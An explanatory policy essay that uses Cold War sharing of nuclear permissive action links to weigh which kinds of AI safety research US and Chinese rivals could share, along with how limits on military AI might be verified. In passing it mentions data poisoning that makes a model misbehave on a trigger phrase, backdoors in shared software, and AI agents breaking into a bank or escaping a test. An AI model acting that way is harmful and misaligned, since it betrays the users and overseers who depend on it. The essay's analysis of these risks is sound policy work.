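In 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons very lightly guarded. He pressed for a lock that would make a stolen weapon useless. The first of these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), blocked the arming circuit until someone entered a short numerical code, which the crew would receive only with an order to use the weapon. Later PALs had longer codes, shut down after several wrong guesses and were built deep inside the warhead, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass them.

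A permissive action link (PAL) makes an unauthorized nuclear explosion less likely, which benefits the other side too, and it does not make the bomb more powerful or accurate. The United States therefore shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Soviet engineers could fit their own locks to their own warheads, so neither side had to show the other a weapon.

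China asked for the same help and did not get it. In 1982 Agnew, by then retired from Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts wanted help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* by Siegfried Hecker (2026), a later director of Los Alamos. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, and the legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear power under the treaty's definition.

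After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration spent close to $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but it did not share PALs, partly because sharing them would have revealed too much about American weapons. Some Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares American decisions of this kind in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He stresses the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). A government can share a simple device by describing it, but sharing a complex one usually requires engineers to work side by side, because much of what they know is practical skill that isn't written down. An American helping to fit a modern PAL to a Chinese warhead would have to learn how the warhead worked, and might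 reveal something about American ones. Complexity does not fully explain the refusal in 1982, though, since officials could have given China the same basic description the Soviets had received twenty years earlier.

American and Chinese scientists did work side by side on other nuclear safety problems. From 1984 the Department of Energy's laboratories trained Chinese specialists to measure and keep track of nuclear material. By July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they went on to lay the foundation for China's system for safeguarding such material. The training needed as much hands-on teaching as a lock would have, but it covered measuring instruments and record-keeping, which reveal little about a warhead. Whether rivals can share safety knowledge therefore seems to depend more on what the hands-on work reveals than on how much of it is needed.

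Contacts between the weapons laboratories were riskier, and both sides used them to gather information. Agnew took rock samples home from Lop Nur because Los Alamos wanted to know how the ground there carried shock waves, which helps in estimating the size of a distant test. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. The laboratories' cooperation ended in the late 1990s, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

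### Four risks and four kinds of AI safety work

Bucknall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They assess four risks of working with a rival on safety research:

- The work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could expose other secrets, such as how a country defends its power grid.
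- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then compare four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and shared definitions. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. They rate the risks in the four areas as follows.

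| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

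They conclude that cooperation is easier on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, although they do not advise against cooperating on any of the four. The ratings are their own judgements and cover only the risks. Protocols score best because they mostly record what both sides already know, which also limits how much either side can learn from them.

Verification can stay fairly safe if both sides agree beforehand what inspectors may see. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory carrying only certified sensors with a fixed resolution.

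### Reporting incidents and following instructions

If the two governments wrote a common form for reporting AI incidents, they would have to define an incident, decide how serious one must be to report, and agree what a report should contain and who should receive it. None of this would help anyone build a better model, so the first two risks are minimal. The risk to other secrets depends on what the form asks for. A report that a government has stopped an AI agent that broke into a bank would reveal very little, but naming the software flaw the agent used would help other attackers until the bank repaired it. The form could leave out the flaw or ask for it later.

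A rival could do little direct harm with a reporting form, but each government might push for a definition that favours itself. For example, the definition might cover an agent that escapes from a company's own test but not a criminal's use of a downloaded model. American companies, which keep more of their best models on their own servers, would then have more to report than Chinese ones.

Joint work on making models follow instructions reliably is much riskier. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as safety work that also improves a model's performance. It helped turn programs that could only continue a piece of text into assistants that people would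 pay for.

A small gain in reliability can make a large difference to a long task. An AI agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). If joint research raises the rate for each step to 99 per cent, the agent will succeed about 82 per cent of the time. The calculation is the same whether the agent is closing a company's accounts or finding and tracking a warship.

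Bucknall and colleagues do not assess joint RLHF research, but it does badly on all four of the risks they consider. The research would improve the best models, and the laboratory with the weaker methods would gain more. The researchers would have to compare training data that companies guard closely. One side could secretly add examples to the shared data to teach a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears.

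A nuclear lock is a separate part, so an engineer can describe it without describing the bomb. An AI model's tendency to follow instructions is stored in the same weights as its skills, and training that improves one often improves the other.

AI safety work is easier to share with rivals when it makes models less capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends shared filters that strip a model's training data of material useful for making weapons. Such a filter would leave a rival's model with less information about making pathogens and would not improve the rival's drones. But a detailed list of what to remove also shows which material is dangerous.

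### Objections and replies

Safer systems spread faster, so a government has reason to hesitate before sharing even safety methods that look harmless. American locks made it easier to keep thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. Bengio and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the use of AI agents, and call progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". They mean this as a recommendation, but it could worry an American general, because if the Chinese army is holding back from using AI that breaks down, better safety methods will remove its reason to do so.

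Accidents could even become more common. If a new method makes each use of a system a quarter as likely to cause an accident, and the army then uses the system ten times as often, it will have two and a half times as many accidents.

Evaluation can also reveal weaknesses. A government that learns which disguises fool a rival's targeting system can use them to hide its tanks. The techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also improve it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a prompt that raised scores on many tasks and that some developers now include in their models' standing instructions.

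A rival may also take the help and give nothing back. Hecker acknowledges that China, which learned a great deal from American scientists, is on its way to becoming nearly the equal of Russia and the United States as a nuclear power. He rejects the view that it got there mainly by theft, which he thinks underestimates China's capacity to innovate. He also credits cooperation with making China a more responsible nuclear state. His strongest evidence is civilian: in 1994 he found nuclear security at a civilian institute in Beijing lax or non-existent, and he has seen it change dramatically over some 40 visits since. But he took part in the exchanges he is judging, and nobody can know how China's arsenal would have grown without them.

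The best reply to these objections is that one side's accident can hurt the other. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts. Americans would have been safer if the Soviet system had worked better. Better Chinese targeting, by contrast, would reduce strikes on the wrong ships but also help China hit the ships it intended to. A government therefore has more reason to help with a rival's warning systems, whose errors are the main danger, than with weapons that are dangerous when they work.

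Much of the knowledge is also already public. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Most American safety papers still have no foreign author. Any laboratory can follow the published papers on RLHF, so refusing to discuss it would not keep it from a rival. But companies also have unpublished methods, and a rival would want those most.

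MacCarthy and Schonander propose exchanges without concessions, which would remove some of the worry about a rival that gives nothing back. Their agenda includes testing models before release, and sharing a test often requires little more than describing the procedure. It also includes alignment, which they describe as ensuring that models do what their users intend. Detailed exchanges on alignment would run into the same problem as joint RLHF research, because the methods could also help make military models do what soldiers intend.

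### Checking limits on military AI alone

Rivals can exchange safety methods without inspectors, but a deal that limited military AI and left commercial AI free would require them. Each government would want to know that the other's armed forces were keeping to the limit and that commercial companies were not doing the forbidden work for the military.

The 2026 position paper that recounts Petrov's story proposes limiting and monitoring computing power only for military AI. It suggests that the amount of computing power may be more closely tied to specific dangers in military systems than in general ones. If research confirms this, participating countries could build tamper-resistant monitoring for their military projects without monitoring anyone else. The paper presents the link as a hypothesis, and small drones, which need very little computing power, are a reason to doubt it.

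Inspectors would need a list of the computers that the armed forces use for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes ways to check such a list, including counting the chips at a site and re-running some of the declared work to confirm it happened as stated. The proposals mainly concern general-purpose AI. If a deal covered only military AI, inspectors would also have to look for undeclared military work in the commercial data centres that the deal was meant to leave alone.

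Suppose a commercial data centre runs 10,000 computing jobs a month, ten of them secretly for the army. Inspectors who examined 100 jobs at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the ten. They would have to examine about 2,060 jobs to raise that chance to nine in ten, and almost all of those jobs would belong to ordinary businesses. They would also have to recognise a military job, which is difficult because a model that learns to spot lorries in photographs could be for a toll road or a bomber. The army could also avoid the inspectors by copying a company's published model, as the PLA already does.

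Inspectors have no instrument that can distinguish a military AI model from a commercial one, as they did for nuclear missiles. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

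*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a simpler deal, in which each country declares every very large training run, whatever its purpose, and lets the other monitor it. Even then, monitoring could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Governments would respond by restricting access, which would leave doubts about compliance. Opponents of the deal could use those doubts to demand closer inspection, which would revive the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviets offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

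Daley's remedy is "filterability", his term for a monitoring system that reveals whether a country has kept a rule and as little else as possible. The inspected country should also be able to check what the system has collected. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. He also points out that a limit on training becomes less useful when developers can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it runs.

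*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting both military and commercial AI, which avoids having to tell them apart. The agreement would start with transparency measures and later limit the development of more capable general models, while still allowing safe, narrow ones. Inspectors would not have to ask who a large training run was for, but companies would lose the next generation of their most valuable products. The agreement would do little about a small model that only guides a drone, unless negotiators wrote a separate rule for weapons.

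Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, explains why verification is so difficult in a reply to Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He calls it a "double-distinguishability problem", because outsiders who cannot easily tell military software from civilian also cannot easily tell whether a particular drone or satellite contains AI at all. He therefore suggests steps that do not require anyone to inspect the software:

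- notifying each other of exercises with drone swarms
- requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons when the two countries' ships or aircraft meet in peacetime
- promising not to fake official messages with AI
- sharing the principles and procedures, but not the code, that each side uses to test military AI

These proposals resemble the first PAL exchange, because each side can explain what it does without opening a weapon. Some are easier to check than others, since the other side can see a drone exercise but not a person's approval. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the same collection, warns that the human role in many systems is little more than a formality, and wants governments to be able to show that human control is real.

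### What American and Chinese researchers do together

Researchers from the United States and China already cooperate on protocols, the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky. Scientists met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and met again on 18 and 19 May 2026. The second meeting's report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Its steering committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two of China's best-known experts on AI and its governance, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. The month after the meeting, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies.

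The report combines a research agenda with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The principles draw on how American and Chinese developers work, so each side can learn from the other without revealing how it trains its models. The 2026 agenda also gives more weight to helping society cope when prevention fails, for example by repairing software flaws faster. The cooperation consists mainly of agreeing on what to study, and the laboratories still do most of the work separately. The contributors include two people from an institute under China's industry ministry, but the list includes no American government agency.

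Experts also discuss military AI in unofficial meetings known as Track II talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one such dialogue, on AI and national security, since October 2019, and Kahl and Sun wrote their proposals as members of it. These talks let people with government experience try out ideas that officials cannot yet endorse, but the participants cannot commit anyone to carrying them out.

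Such contacts can outlast official cooperation, as they have in nuclear security. The American and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing ten years ago. Strategic competition has since derailed their official work on the subject, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit organisation. In July 2026 NTI brought experts from both countries back to the centre for another unofficial dialogue.
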